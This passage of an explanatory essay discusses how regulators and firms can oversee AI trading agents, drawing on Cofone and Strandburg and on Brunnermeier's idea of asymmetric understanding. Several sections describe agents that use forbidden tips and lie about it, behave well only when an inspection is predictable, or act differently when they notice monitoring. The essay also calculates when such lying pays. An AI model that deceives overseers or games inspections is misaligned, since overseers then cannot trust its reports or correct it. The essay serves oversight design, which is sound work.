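An operator that has broken a rule can also say that disclosure would help its rivals. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) discusses this problem for algorithms that make decisions about people, such as loan applicants. Companies and public bodies often say that openness would expose trade secrets or let people game the system. Cofone and Strandburg argue that nobody should accept such claims at face value, because they can hide bias or inefficiency. They recommend disclosing in stages, in part, through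 an intermediary or only to some audiences, and argue that these options leave far fewer cases where complete secrecy is justifiable.

They also suggest a way to decide when to look closer. A decision-maker can safely disclose some information, such as how often an algorithm makes each kind of error. If the errors look suspicious, the decision-maker has to explain them or reveal more. For trading agents, a platform could count how often each one cancelled its orders or sold something it still needed to buy. If the count was high, the operator would have to open the sealed plan to a regulator.

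Such a count should start an inquiry but not settle it, because an agent may sometimes sell only to add noise, as the insider does in Huddart and colleagues' model. If the agent had sealed its random numbers in advance, it could show the regulator that the sale followed from the draw and that it had not invented this excuse afterwards. The sale might still break the market's rules.

Operators should also face a penalty for weak confidentiality requests, or they will all make them. In Agarwal and colleagues' data, the SEC was more likely to refuse requests from hedge funds that had often been refused before, which gave funds a reason not to make weak ones. This would work for AI agents only if the record of refusals were tied to the operator rather than the account.

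### Reports that the overseer cannot understand

The overseer may receive a complete and honest report and still not understand it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) calls this **asymmetric understanding** and distinguishes it from asymmetric information, in which one side merely lacks a fact. For example, a seller who doesn't know the GPU agent's deadline would understand it if told. Under asymmetric understanding, one side can predict how the other will respond, while the other's best account of the first side is wrong in ways that matter.

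His example is a 2016 game of Go between the champion Lee Sedol and DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Commentators first took AlphaGo's 37th move for a mistake, although they could see the whole board. They later worked out why the move was strong, and the asymmetry disappeared. An overseer reading a trading log may not have that much time.

Brunnermeier doubts that an agent's own explanations solve the problem. Economists can often design contracts that make honesty a human agent's best choice. He argues that an AI agent's account of itself is "cheap talk" because it comes from the same opaque process it describes, and no such contract gives the agent a reason to be truthful. He accepts that written reasoning can expose assumptions and errors, but says overseers need to test it, for instance by changing the agent's inputs.

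Human approval of large trades has a similar weakness. People who have to approve too many trades stop reading them, but if they approve only a few, the agent acts unchecked most of the time. And a person who does not understand a trade approves it blindly. Brunnermeier writes that approval then restores liability without restoring control.

#### Separate markets and random checks

One of his remedies is to divide markets, with one venue for slow, simple orders and another for fast trading dominated by AI. People could then keep trading if the AI venue failed, and a regulator could shut that venue down without stopping all trade. However, dividing a market lowers liquidity in normal times. If it doubled price impact in the GPU market to 4 cents per 10,000 hours, buying 200,000 hours would cost the client $80,000 in price impact instead of $40,000. Operators might also pass their agents off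 as people to reach the slower venue. Separation limits the damage that a misunderstood agent can do, but it doesn't help the overseer understand the agent.

Brunnermeier also argues that authorities should sometimes act at random. Central banks have often been deliberately vague about which institutions they would rescue, so that none relies on a rescue. He expects AI agents to work out the real policy from a central bank's past behaviour. He thinks a central bank could stay unpredictable to them only by choosing genuinely at random within announced limits.

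The same argument applies to overseers choosing which logs to inspect. An agent that can predict inspections has to behave only when one is due. The agent in the previous section received a forbidden tip worth $200 and faced a $1,000 fine for using it. If inspectors read a random quarter of all logs and recognise every violation, using the tip and lying about it loses the agent $50 on average. If they recognise only half of the violations, the agent gains $75 on average, and they would have to inspect more than 40% of logs to deter it. Random inspection therefore works well against an agent that anticipates inspections, but overseers still need to understand the logs well enough to recognise violations.

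Brunnermeier proposes barring companies from releasing an AI model until the supervisor has a more capable one. This would be hard to enforce, because developers have their newest models first. Many AI reviewers would help only if they differed from one another. He compares a hundred near-identical reviewers to one reviewer voting a hundred times. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack faced a version of this problem when they relied on agents built on one of the models involved.

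#### How much does an overseer need to understand?

Brunnermeier presents asymmetric understanding as an adverse scenario to prepare for, and thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks. Cofone and Strandburg are less worried about inscrutable systems. They say the problem is often overstated, because developers can disclose a good deal about even the most opaque algorithm, such as what data they trained it on and what errors it makes.

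Brunnermeier's own definition of understanding allows this reply. He says that someone understands a thing, relative to a particular question, if learning more about its inner workings would not change the answer. Doctors used aspirin for seven decades before anyone explained how it worked, and the explanation did not change how they prescribed it. Likewise, the firm only needs to know whether its agent will stop at 200,000 hours, stay below the price ceiling and not act on forbidden tips. A simple program that blocks any purchase above the limits can guarantee the first two, whatever the agent is thinking. This fits Brunnermeier's preference for blunt rules over finely tuned ones.

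The question about tips is harder, because no limit on prices or quantities can answer it. The firm could copy the agent and its market partway through the month, as Tran and Yu did, and put a forbidden tip into one copy. If only that copy then bought more, the firm would have evidence that the agent used the tip, whatever it reported. Brunnermeier points to experiments in which AI models behaved differently when they saw signs of monitoring. Running the test at random times, on copies that look exactly like the live market, would make it harder for the agent to tell that it was being tested.
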